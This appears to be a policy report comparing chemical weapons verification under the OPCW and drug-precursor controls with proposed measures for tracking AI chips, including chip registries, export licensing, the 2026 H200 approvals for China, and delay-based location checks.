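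The OPCW's Declaration Assessment Team had meanwhile been looking for gaps in Syria's declaration. From 2014 to 2024 it raised 26 issues with the Syrian government and closed only seven. Under its questioning, Syria amended the declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research and development sites, work on six more warfare agents and a substantial quantity of munitions. In 2018 inspectors also detected a Schedule 2 chemical at a research centre in Barzah, and six years later Syria had still not given them enough information to resolve the issue. The team could therefore show that the declaration was incomplete, but not where the missing weapons were.

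That changed after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024 and the new authorities agreed to cooperate. Besides the 26 declared locations, the OPCW now has information about more than 100 others that may have been involved in the programme. In August 2025 former weapons experts told it that there were 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW asked the authorities to leave them where they were, but security problems delayed its visit until January 2026, and by then the cylinders were gone.

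Syrian officials said the items had been removed on 24 December and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) adds that inspectors who went to the scrapyard saw parts that may have come from them. The Syrian government opened an investigation.

In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals and equipment, at several sites in Syria. Some of the rockets were of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). By September the Syrian authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such effort since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

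The state news agency reported that Syria had handed over about 100,000 documents (Jeles, 2026, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*). In November it reported that the OPCW's head, Sabrina Dallafior, had praised the government's cooperation (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). The OPCW has begun a complete inventory of Syria's chemical weapons programme, more than twelve years after the country's first declaration (OPCW, 2026).

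The OPCW's methods deserve credit because it was right about the gap from early on. But inspectors found the undeclared weapons only after a change of government gave them access to sites, papers and former staff. An AI agreement could not count on a change of government to provide such access. If the United States or China accurately declared 95 per cent of its chips, inspectors could count those chips perfectly and still know nothing about the other 5 per cent.

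### Why trade records rarely match

The OPCW can partly check whether declarations are complete by comparing trade records, because two governments report on each shipment. If one declares an export and the other declares no matching import, at least one of them has made a mistake or is hiding something. For 2023, governments declared 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between members, of which 807 were above the declaration threshold. The OPCW found discrepancies in 567 of those 807, about 70 per cent, involving 89 countries.

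Records for the most dangerous chemicals match much better. For 28 of the 29 Schedule 1 transfers that year, the sending and receiving governments both notified the OPCW and declared the transfer afterwards. The quantities are tiny, and both governments must give notice before a transfer, so officials on each side know what they will have to report later. Schedule 2 and 3 trade requires no advance notice, and each government compiles its figures separately after the year ends.

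The OPCW's annual report does not break the discrepancies down by cause, but several innocent explanations are likely. The two governments may record a cargo in different years if it leaves in December and arrives in January. An exporter may name the country where its customer has an office, even if the goods go elsewhere. For a mixture, one government may report the full weight and the other only the weight of the listed chemical. Customs codes often group many chemicals together, so an importing government may not notice that one of them is on a schedule. It may also receive no reports from small buyers whose purchases fall below its reporting limit.

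The remedies have been mostly administrative. OPCW staff ask both governments to check their figures, and members discuss the problem in regular consultations. In 2008, members agreed on common definitions of imports and exports that leave out goods in transit. The OPCW has also worked with the World Customs Organization to give heavily traded scheduled chemicals their own customs codes. These steps should remove some causes of the problem, but they depend on companies and customs officers in every trading country filling in forms the same way.

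Because so many mismatches have innocent causes, one caused by diversion is hard to notice. Shipping papers for some of the thiodiglycol that van Anraat bought from Alcolac named Jordan as the destination. Under today's rules, the United States would have declared an export to Jordan, and Jordan would have declared no import. The same mismatch would have appeared if a Jordanian company had imported the chemical and forgotten to file a form.

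If five of the 567 discrepancies concealed diversion and investigators had time to examine 50 chosen at random, they would have only a 37 per cent chance of picking at least one of the five. They could improve their odds by starting with the largest gaps or the least plausible buyers, but a careful smuggler would keep the gaps small and use plausible buyers.

The comparison also comes late. Governments had until the end of March 2024 to declare a shipment made in January 2023, so the two records might not be compared until some fourteen months after the goods had left. And the comparison won't reveal that a buyer imported a chemical openly and then diverted it, because both governments' figures will agree.

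### From a directory of owners to a chip registry

Chip records should be easier to match than chemical records, because a buyer and a seller can refer to the same serial number instead of a weight. Yonadav Shavit, then a computer scientist at Harvard, proposed a directory of chip owners in a 2023 paper on verifying limits to large training runs. Inspectors would use the directory to find chips and check a sample for evidence of what the chips had computed.

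Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) describes such tracking under a treaty between rival governments. Verifiers first locate the chips, either through owners' reports and physical inspections or by monitoring the factories that make them. They then keep track of the chips with cameras in data centres or security features on the chips themselves.

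The two researchers recommend monitoring both chips and data centres but expect chips to be the more reliable target. They argue that secret data centres may be hard to detect, and that better distributed training will let many separate sites work as one. The chip supply chain, by contrast, is narrow enough to monitor. Al Ramiah and colleagues, in their 2025 plan for a global regime, extend tracking to components and users.

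A working chip registry would need an entry for each important event in a chip's life:

| Event | Who makes the entry | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Packaging plant or chip designer | Final test record and an identity built into the silicon |
| Sale | Seller, then buyer | Matching confirmations from both |
| Installation or move | Owner | Site address and a signed message from the chip |
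| Repair | Owner and repair depot | One entry linking the old and new serial numbers |
| Scrapping, loss or theft | Owner | Witnessed destruction, return to the maker or a police report |

Most chips already have serial numbers, but labels are easy to replace, as prosecutors say happened in warehouses in the Houston case. A secret cryptographic key stored inside the processor would be harder to fake. The chip could use the key to sign a message that proves its identity, a process called attestation. An inspector could check the signature without opening the server, and a forger would have to extract the key from the chip. A registry could begin with ordinary serial numbers and add attestation as owners replace their hardware.

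Both parties should confirm a sale, because a dishonest seller could otherwise clear its account by inventing a buyer. Until the buyer confirms, the chip stays on the seller's account and the seller has to explain where it is. A buyer who has installed the chip can also supply a message signed by the chip. A distributor with sealed boxes in a warehouse cannot easily do this, so the registry would have to accept weaker evidence from distributors.

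Two confirmations do not help if both parties are lying. In the Keelung case, Flying Tiger was a real company on Nvidia's approved list and would presumably have confirmed buying all 130 servers. The registry would have had two matching entries for each sale while the servers went to China. But inspectors would also have had serial numbers from the registry to look for at a named address, and Flying Tiger could not have produced the chips.

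Owners might keep their entries up to date more reliably if they had money at stake. A government could charge a refundable deposit of, say, 5 per cent of the price ($2,000 on a $40,000 chip) and return it in yearly instalments while the records stayed accurate. The head of Flying Tiger allegedly received almost $36,000 per chip, so a deposit of this size would not deter smugglers. It would be useful mainly because unclaimed instalments would alert officials to chips whose owners had stopped reporting.

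### Balancing the account

Once a registry exists, an auditor can compare the number of chips made with the number whose fate is known. Suppose a manufacturer makes 100,000 chips. Owners scrap 2,000, inspectors find 88,000 on site, and original buyers resell another 7,000 with matching records on both sides:

missing = made − scrapped − found on site − resold with matching records

missing = 100,000 − 2,000 − 88,000 − 7,000 = 3,000

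The auditor can use the registry to find and question the last owner of each missing chip. The gap is large enough to matter because, if algorithms keep improving at the rate discussed earlier, about 2,700 H100s could next year train a model in 90 days that needs about 16,000 today.

Each term in the calculation can be wrong. The 7,000 resold chips have only moved to other accounts, and someone must still check that the new owners have them. Scrapping is the easiest entry to abuse, because destroyed chips leave little to inspect. The OPCW faced this problem in Aleppo, where it had to judge from fragments in a scrapyard whether 75 cylinders had been destroyed. A registry could require owners to return dead chips to the maker, which would read each chip's identity before destroying it.

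Repairs create false alarms. When a chip fails, a technician may send it to a depot and install a spare within hours. The total at the data centre stays the same, but an inspector who checks serial numbers will find one registered chip missing and one unregistered chip present. The legitimate repair will look like two violations unless someone links the two serial numbers.

Late entries have a similar effect, which a simple formula describes:

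chips that appear misplaced at any time = chips moved per year × average reporting delay in years

Suppose that owners resell 7,000 chips a year and replace 3 per cent of the 88,000 installed ones, or 2,640. Even if nobody diverts anything, the registry will be wrong about this many chips:

| Average delay | Unrecorded resales | Unrecorded repairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine months | 5,250 | 1,980 | 7,230 |
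| 30 days | 575 | 217 | 792 |
| 7 days | 134 | 51 | 185 |

If owners report once a year by the end of March, as governments do under the CWC, the average delay is nine months. The false alarms would then be more than twice the size of the 3,000-chip gap. With a seven-day delay, they would be a small fraction of it, and auditors could follow up each one. A chip registry therefore needs to be updated continuously rather than once a year, perhaps with automatic location reports to confirm the entries. Inspectors should allow a short grace period before they treat a mismatch as suspicious.

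### Old chips, secret factories and trade secrets

A registry that began tomorrow would miss the chips already in use, equivalent to about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025. Each government would first have to declare its existing chips, as Syria declared its chemical weapons in 2013. If a country with two million chips left out 5 per cent, 100,000 would go undeclared, about six times the number needed for the 16,000-chip training run.

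Manufacturers' sales records could provide a starting total, but they become less useful once the first buyer resells the hardware. Owners of smuggled chips would have a particular reason not to declare them. An amnesty might persuade some to register, although the United States would then have to tolerate chips that left its control in violation of its own law. If the world's computing capacity doubled every year and makers registered every new chip, the unregistered share would fall to an eighth of its starting level after three years. But the old chips would still work, and better algorithms would let their owners do more with them.

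Undeclared production is a more lasting problem, since a government that owns or directs a chip factory can tell it to report less than it makes. Inspectors could count the large, costly silicon wafers entering the factory, but the number of working chips per wafer varies. A standard wafer has room for about 63 processors the size of an H100, so 2,000 wafers could carry about 126,000. If 79 per cent work, the factory has about 100,000 to sell, but by claiming that only 60 per cent work, it can declare 75,600 and hide nearly 24,000.

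A factory can hide 1,260 chips for each percentage point by which it understates its yield. To check the reported yield, inspectors would need the factory's test records and some way to count the rejected chips. But manufacturers guard yield figures because competitors can use them to infer costs.

Owners would object to a full registry because it would show how much computing power each company has, who supplied it and when it is about to expand. It would also show where armed forces keep their chips. Publishing the whole registry would let outside researchers look for errors, but governments are unlikely to accept this for military or intelligence sites.

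The OPCW shows that an international body can keep such information confidential for a long time. Its annual report still refers to one former owner of chemical weapons only as "a State Party", because that government asked for its name to be protected. A chip registry could also avoid holding as much sensitive information. An owner could file its inventory as a cryptographic commitment, a kind of sealed record that the owner cannot change after filing and that reveals nothing until the owner opens it. Inspectors could then ask the owner to open only the entries for the building they were visiting. Sales would be harder to keep confidential, because someone has to see both sides' records of a transaction to match them.

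### Looking for undeclared chips

The balance calculation covers only chips that someone has registered. To test whether the registry is complete, verifiers need evidence that does not come from the owner. Hidden chips require wafers, memory and electricity, in amounts that an engineer can estimate. The table assumes 50 good processors per wafer, five memory stacks per chip and 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the server and its cooling:

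| Undeclared H100s | Wafers | Memory stacks | Electricity when running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 60 | 15,000 | 4 megawatts |
| 16,000 | 320 | 80,000 | 22 megawatts |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 500,000 | 140 megawatts |

Factory and memory records are the better test for new chips. The wafers for 3,000 chips could be hidden in ordinary production losses, but SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron would find it difficult to overlook 500,000 missing memory stacks. The makers of lithography machines also know where they delivered them, so verifiers can list the places where advanced production is possible. These tests work best when the suppliers are outside the suspected cheat's country. They weaken as China builds more of its own memory and equipment, because one government could then falsify every record in the chain.

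Electricity use provides evidence even about chips sold before the registry began. A site drawing 140 megawatts needs a substation, heavy cables and a large cooling plant, so its operator would struggle to pass it off as a warehouse. A load of four megawatts is much easier to hide inside a factory or an existing data centre. Someone could also spread 16,000 chips over several sites. Grid records would come from the government under suspicion, so outsiders would want to compare them with their own observations.

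Satellite images can show construction, power lines, cooling equipment and sometimes waste heat. They are useful for finding buildings to ask about and checking whether a declared data centre has grown. But they cannot show how many chips are inside, whether the chips are for AI or who owns them. An operator can also hide a small cluster underground or inside an industrial complex. An unexplained building with a large power supply would justify a request to inspect it, but not an accusation.

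People who have worked on a secret project may know more than any of these records show. Former experts told the OPCW about the cylinders near Aleppo, and Scher and Thiergart consider interviews and whistleblower programmes likely to be effective for AI too. A large undeclared cluster would need engineers, electricians and buyers, any of whom might report it. Protecting them would be difficult because the government they were reporting on would also control the police.

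## Licensing transfers and certifying the end user

Governments compare trade records months after the goods have left. The licensing decision comes before shipment and is the exporting government's best chance to stop a sale unilaterally. To decide well, officials need to know who will use the goods and for what, and they learn most of this from the buyer.

### Chemical transfers by schedule

The CWC's transfer rules are stricter for more dangerous chemicals, and strictest for trade with countries outside the treaty. At the end of 2024 those countries were Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan.

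| Schedule | Transfers between members | Transfers to non-members |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection; both governments notify the OPCW at least 30 days ahead; no onward transfer to a third country | None |
| 2 | Allowed, with annual declarations | None since April 2000, apart from dilute mixtures and consumer goods |
| 3 | Allowed, with annual declarations | Allowed with an end-use certificate |

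Advance notice is practical for Schedule 1 because so few shipments need it. Only 17 governments declared Schedule 1 transfers for 2023. Even so, the 30-day wait caused problems for shipments of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison that laboratories use in diagnostic tests. Members amended the rule in 1999, and saxitoxin shipments of up to five milligrams for medical or diagnostic use now require notice only by the time they leave.

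Schedule 2 trade is much larger, and the OPCW put it at about 9,336 tonnes among 59 members in 2023. Members may neither export these chemicals to non-members nor import from them. This ban is easy to apply because a customs officer needs to know only the country and the chemical. For its first three years, the treaty allowed members to export Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members with a certificate, as it still does for Schedule 3.

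### What the certificate contains

Before a Schedule 3 chemical goes to a non-member, the exporting government must obtain a certificate from the recipient state. It has to cover five points:

- a promise that the chemical will serve only purposes the treaty permits
- a promise that nobody will transfer it onward
- the types and quantities of the chemicals
- their end uses
- the names and addresses of the end users

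Members later agreed that a government authority in the importing country, rather than the buyer, must issue the certificate. They also waived the certificate for mixtures containing 30 per cent or less of a Schedule 3 chemical and for goods in retail packaging.

No international body is responsible for checking that the certificate is accurate. The exporting government must take the "necessary measures" to ensure peaceful use, but the certificate is the only measure the treaty specifies. OPCW inspectors have no right to visit plants in non-member states, so for exports to those states the treaty relies on a signed promise.

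This trade is small. The OPCW reports that seven members declared 2023 exports of four Schedule 3 chemicals to three non-members, but it does not name the countries. An exporting government with so few shipments to follow could send someone from its embassy to each end user, though it can choose whether to do so.

A government signature is still an improvement on the papers that Iraq's brokers used in the 1980s, when a single false certificate was enough to get several hundred tonnes of precursors released. A broker would now have to forge an official document or find an official willing to sign a false one. But the exporter usually gets the certificate from the buyer, who has the most to gain from altering it.

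### Advance notice in the drug-precursor trade

The drug-precursor system avoids this problem because officials in the two countries deal with each other directly. Under the 1988 convention, an importing government can ask for notice before shipments of the more strictly controlled chemicals leave. The exporting government must then report the exporter, the importer, the chemical, the quantity, and the expected date of dispatch and point of entry.

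Since 2006 governments have exchanged most of these pre-export notifications (PENs) through PEN Online, a system run by the INCB. The exporting authority enters the planned shipment. The importing authority checks whether the company exists, has a permit and is ordering a plausible quantity, and can then object or ask for more time. The exporting authority decides whether to release the goods. A trafficker can still lie to both governments, but he cannot forge the importing authority's reply, because the two authorities communicate directly through the system.

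The roughly 34,000 notices in 2025 amount to more than 90 a day. Importing governments have generally objected to only a few per cent of notices. Objections are a poor measure of how much diversion the system prevents, because officials also object when a permit has expired or a company's details are wrong. The system may also deter traffickers from placing orders they expect an official to question, and a count of objections would not include those orders.

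Estimates of national need help officials judge whether an order is too large. In 2006 the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs asked governments to estimate how much ephedrine, pseudoephedrine and two other stimulant precursors their countries lawfully need to import each year. The INCB publishes these estimates. If a country estimates its annual need at two tonnes and has already imported one and a half that year, an order for three more tonnes warrants questions, even if the importer's permit is genuine.

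The estimates are voluntary, and governments don't have to refuse exports that exceed them. Errors in the estimates can also help traffickers. If officials base next year's estimate on last year's imports, a successful diversion raises the estimate and makes the next diversion look normal.

The largest gap comes from governments that do not reply. The convention requires the exporting government to give notice, but does not require the importing government to answer. Some countries have never registered for PEN Online, and others have registered but do not answer notices. An exporting authority that hears nothing by its deadline can either release the shipment or hold it. Holding it penalizes honest buyers for their government's poor administration, but releasing it gives traffickers a reason to order through countries whose officials rarely answer.

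### How the United States licenses chips

AI chips have no equivalent of PEN Online. An exporter applies to BIS and states what it wants to ship, to whom, through which intermediaries and for what use. Other departments, including Defense and State, can review the application. BIS may ask for a signed statement from the buyer. It also requires an end-user statement from China's commerce ministry for many licensed sales to China worth more than $50,000. The ministry's statement is the closest counterpart to the CWC certificate. It is weak evidence for the same reason, since the Chinese government does not share the control's aim.

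The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule published on 15 January, sets the terms for selling H200s to China. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026), the Chinese purchaser must, among other conditions, have export compliance procedures that include customer screening, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the product. The laboratory can confirm what the chip is, but the screening of later customers depends on the Chinese company.

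For buyers elsewhere, BIS has tried checking the company once instead of every shipment. A validated end user is a foreign company that BIS has approved in advance, so exporters can ship specified goods to it without a separate licence each time. In October 2024 BIS opened this status to data centres. A data centre must first meet demanding physical and cybersecurity requirements, according to *export license exception expanded*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the host government must also assure the US government that the technology will be "safe and secure".

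Approving buyers in advance lets officials spend more time on each buyer than they could on each shipment. But it also concentrates risk, because a mistake about one company could release tens of thousands of chips. Flying Tiger's place on Nvidia's private approved list allegedly had this effect on a smaller scale.

### The five-country rule

Until November 2026 an exporter could generally ship AI chips to Singapore or Malaysia without a licence, unless it knew of a forbidden user or use. The BIS rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to Morrison Foerster, it applies to transfers within these countries as well as to imports. A Malaysian owner may therefore need a US licence to resell its servers to another buyer in Malaysia. The rule also restricts the use of chips to serve Chinese companies remotely.

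Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick chose the five because they present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to the rule as quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The rule also directs data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to investigate their customers, "including any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in countries of concern. *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, described the Commerce Department as scrambling to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling.

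The same rule formally withdraws most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have created worldwide licensing tiers. BIS had already said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. A list of five countries costs much less to run than a worldwide system, but smugglers can respond by moving elsewhere, as Iraq did. In the Keelung case, most of the servers allegedly went through Indonesia, which the rule covers, but eight went through Japan, which it doesn't.

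The rule would have helped most with Megaspeed, because a licence application would at least have required an official to look at the company's finances and recent change of owner. It would have helped less in cases where the defendants allegedly lied about the destination, because they were already breaking the law.

Exporters need no licence to sell to buyers headquartered in the United States, or to foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is American, but they must report these transactions to BIS. This spares the government from reviewing every server that a large American cloud company installs in Malaysia, and such a company has much to lose by cheating. But an American headquarters is poor evidence that a small company can be trusted. Hao Global, whose owner pleaded guilty to smuggling, was based in Texas. The reports will therefore be useful only if BIS checks them and is strict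 about which companies qualify.

### The H200 approvals

The sales to China test how carefully BIS reviews buyers when it does require a licence. Earlier in 2026, the Trump administration allowed a company called New Matrix to build H200 chips into AI servers, after a review that was supposed to look for national security risks. The *New York Times* published an investigation on 7 November 2026, and its Turkish edition, *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi* (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026), begins at New Matrix's registered address. The building, in a new industrial park on the edge of Beijing, was an empty shell with wires hanging where the lights should have been.

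New Matrix was 17 months old, had left few traces online and was not listed in the building's directory. The Taiwanese journalist 彭 (2026), in *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」*, summarises the New York Times's finding that Chinese company records link its owner to a private equity fund that Washington had blacklisted in 2024. Two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front for companies connected with the fund. In September the newspaper had found an apparently deserted office at another approved company, Maginfra, which analysts suspect is an offshoot of the blacklisted server maker Inspur.

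None of this proves diversion. Nobody has faced charges over the approvals, and no public evidence shows that New Matrix's chips went to a forbidden user. A company may also register at one address and work at another. But New Matrix was an assembler, so it needed a workshop somewhere, and a reviewer could have asked to see it. Neither company answered the newspaper's questions. The Commerce Department said it carefully assesses the risks of each application, and pointed to $324 million in penalties in 2025 and more than 90 new enforcement staff in 2026. Those figures concern violations after a sale and are little evidence of how BIS examines a buyer beforehand.

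Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, doubted that either Commerce or Nvidia was doing enough to make sure buyers followed their licence terms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*. Pressure from above may be part of the explanation. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pushed staff to speed up the approvals. He sometimes did so over other agencies' objections, according to Stanciuc's (2026) summary of the report, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*. If this is right, more staff or better forms would not have been enough. West German officials who handled exports to Libya also had warnings that their superiors allegedly did not want to hear.

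Licence records are normally confidential, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee published some on 19 November. Its *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) says that companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS approved more than 879,000. It also alleges that Nvidia's applications relied on "possible chip-smuggling fronts". The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026. They include 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

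BIS therefore approved about a quarter of the chips, but it did not necessarily refuse the rest, since some applications may have overlapped or still been pending. All four buyers are on a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military companies. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that the Pentagon added some recipients to the list only after BIS had cleared their licences. A review on the day of approval can miss a risk that another department recognises a few months later, which is a reason to give licences an expiry date or to review them before each shipment.

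Delivery also did not promptly follow approval. The records carry the label "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reported in May that nothing had arrived because Beijing had told its technology companies to wait. In July, Kessler told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). By early November, however, Reuters was reporting that about 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

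If both accounts are right, most of those chips reached Hong Kong after mid-July. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so BIS can no longer stop them at the border. It now depends on the licence conditions and on whoever controls the warehouse. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so 600,000 of them would come close to Epoch AI's median estimate for all the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

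### Making the promise testable

An end-use certificate is a buyer's promise about how it will use the goods, and a dishonest buyer can easily sign one. The signer may be out of reach of the exporting country's courts by the time anyone discovers the lie. Officials can make the promise more useful by tying it to facts they can check before or soon after delivery.

| Addition | What it tests | Past case where it might have helped | How it can fail |
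|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation by the importing government | Whether the buyer exists and has a plausible need | Freight companies named as destinations in the Los Angeles case | The government does not reply or does not share the aim |
| Ownership and financing checks | Whether the buyer is acting for someone else | Megaspeed | Nominee owners and loans through several companies |
| Comparison with powered space | Whether the buyer can run the chips | Keelung | The buyer shows the same space to several sellers |
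| Delivery check | Whether the chips arrived | Keelung | The buyer moves them afterwards |
| Liability for the seller | Whether the seller has looked for warning signs | Keelung | The seller is abroad or has no money |

A chip version of PEN Online looks manageable. If the world bought 10 million AI chips a year in orders averaging 500, exporters would file 20,000 notices a year, fewer than the drug-precursor system already handles. Such a system would work best with governments such as Singapore's, whose officers joined the American visit to Megaspeed. Sales to China would be out of its reach because the government there does not treat reselling smuggled chips as a crime. If another country's government did not reply to a notice, exporters could treat that as a refusal for large orders and as consent for small ones, but they would have to add up repeated small orders by the same buyer.

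Ownership checks need to cover more than whether a company's name is on a blacklist. BIS wrote a rule extending restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates, but in November 2025 it suspended the rule until 9 November 2026, unless the suspension is extended (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The rule was therefore not in force when BIS approved New Matrix. It might not have applied anyway, because the reporting links the owner to the fund but doesn't establish who controlled the company. Bank records are harder to disguise than share registers. A new company with little money that orders thousands of chips has to get the funds from someone, and in the Los Angeles case the payments pointed to China although the shipping papers did not.

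The comparison with powered space has no equivalent for chemicals and may be the most useful of the five. An official or seller can work out how many more chips a site can run:

room for new chips = (contracted power − power in use − power reserved for other orders) ÷ power per chip

Suppose a data centre has a contract for 20 megawatts, uses eight and has reserved five for chips on order. The remaining seven megawatts could power 5,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, so an order for 12,000 would need an explanation. In the Keelung case, 130 servers at roughly 14 kilowatts each would have needed about 1.8 megawatts before cooling. The data centre's electricity contract could have shown whether it had that much power available.

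Sellers need to share the figure for reserved power, because a buyer could otherwise use one empty hall to justify orders from Nvidia, Dell and Supermicro at once. The data centre's landlord or electricity company should supply the numbers, since the buyer can invent them. This test does not suit assemblers such as New Matrix, which do not run the chips for long. Officials would instead have to look at the assembler's workshop and the customers for its finished servers.

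A delivery check can limit losses if the seller ships in stages. If someone independent of the sales staff had looked for the first two Keelung servers before the seller shipped the next 64, the alleged fraud might have ended there. A more patient smuggler would install the first batch honestly, so inspectors should also check later batches at random. If 20 out of 400 deliveries in a year were false and inspectors chose 40 at random, they would have an 88 per cent chance of catching at least one false delivery, but they would probably miss most of them.

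Liability gives the seller a reason to make these checks properly. American law already punishes sellers who knowingly export to a forbidden user, but a seller can protect itself by not asking questions. A law could instead hold the seller responsible for missing chips unless it can show that it checked the buyer's premises, power and ownership. For a seller who thinks only about money, the fine must exceed

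profit from the sale ÷ chance of discovery

If a doubtful sale earns $100,000 and investigators discover a quarter of such sales, the fine has to be more than $400,000 to deter the seller. Holding sellers liable for every missing chip, however careful they had been, would be simpler to enforce but would make them avoid small and unfamiliar customers, most of whom are honest.

### Cost and delay

Companies object that licensing takes time, and for AI chips the delay is expensive. A $40,000 chip that stays useful for five years loses about $22 in value each day, so a 60-day wait costs about $1,300 per chip, or $13 million on an order of 10,000. The buyer may also be paying for an empty data centre. A precursor chemical stored for two months usually loses much less value.

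For regular customers, the best answer to this objection is approval in advance, because they wait once instead of at every order. New customers would still wait, but a fixed deadline for decisions would let them plan. The saxitoxin amendment is a useful precedent because members shortened the notice period only for a narrow group of shipments where they found it did more harm than good.

Uncertainty can hurt companies as much as the wait itself. BIS put the November rule into effect as soon as it appeared in the Federal Register, before taking comments, which are open until 19 January 2027. Some shipments already on their way qualify for a 30-day grace period. A longer warning would have helped honest companies plan, but it would also have given smugglers time to stock up, as Iraq tried to do when it expected controls on precursors.

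Chipmakers also argue that strict licensing sends customers to foreign competitors. Industry and allied governments protested against the AI Diffusion Rule before Washington abandoned it. The argument has some force against licensing requirements that cover whole countries, since a Thai company that cannot get an answer from BIS may buy from Huawei. It is weaker against checks on a buyer's lease and power supply, which take days and need not lead to a refusal.

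End-user checks cost little relative to the price of a large chip order. A $20,000 site visit would add 0.05 per cent to the price of 1,000 chips worth $40 million. The same visit would have cost a tenth of the declared value of Alcolac's 120-ton cargo of thiodiglycol. Chemical exporters could reasonably say they could not afford to visit every customer, but that argument does not hold for sellers of large AI clusters.

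## Checking a chip's location from a distance

Licences and site visits concern where a good is supposed to go, but finding out where it went is harder. American customs officers had to follow Alcolac's chemical cargo for ten weeks because the drums had no way to report their position. An AI chip with power and a network connection can do this, so checking location remotely has almost no precedent in chemical monitoring.

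The closest equivalent to the Alcolac operation is putting a tracker in the packaging. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in selected chip shipments they thought were at high risk of diversion. Such a tracker follows the box, so it is of little use once someone has unpacked the servers. At about that point, when the new owner switches the chip on, it becomes possible to check the chip itself.

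### Timing a reply

Satellite navigation does not suit data centres well, because the signals are weak indoors and an owner could feed the receiver false ones. Internet addresses are no better, since an owner can route traffic through another country. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that the most promising methods measure delay. They work like this:

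1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the result. This signed message is a form of attestation.
3. The server checks that the signature belongs to the right chip and notes how long the reply took.
4. The verifier converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

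Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, and they have to go both ways:

maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply that arrives after one millisecond therefore shows that the chip is within about 100 km of the server. The random number stops the owner from sending a recording of an earlier reply, and the signature stops another machine from replying in the chip's place. The owner can delay a reply, but this only makes the chip look farther away. A relay next to the server doesn't help either, because it has to forward the number to the chip and wait for the signature.

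Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the 2024 smuggling estimate, on checking a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia: if the reply comes back quickly enough, officials "can rule out that the chip is further away". Export control seldom requires the chip's exact position. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a signal would take at least 20 milliseconds to make the round trip. Any faster reply to a server in Singapore rules out Hainan and everywhere farther away. Taiwan is harder because Taipei is only about 250 km from the Chinese city of Fuzhou, so a reply to a server in Taipei would have to arrive within 2.5 milliseconds to rule out Fuzhou.

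The formula assumes the signal travels by fibre. Radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond, so someone with a private microwave link could reply from 150 km away in one millisecond. A smuggler is unlikely to build one, but a verifier who suspects a government should use the higher speed.

### Several servers and slow networks

One server can only place a chip somewhere inside a circle. If three servers in different cities each get a reply, the chip must be in the area where the three circles overlap. More servers usually make this area smaller, especially when they surround the chip.

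In practice the circles are much too large, because cables rarely run in straight lines and each piece of network equipment adds a delay. Every millisecond the chip spends signing also adds 100 km to the radius. *AI compute governance* works through an example with a delay of 0.03 milliseconds per kilometre, six times the minimum for fibre. At that rate a chip 100 km away takes six milliseconds to reply, and the verifier can prove only that it is within 600 km.

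Verifiers can correct for this by measuring normal delays between servers at known locations, then estimating where the chip probably is. This estimate is more precise than the cap but easier to manipulate, because the owner can shift it by adding delays selectively. An official who wants to accuse a company of smuggling should rely on the cap as far as possible. A late reply is weaker evidence, since network congestion can delay a reply just as distance can.

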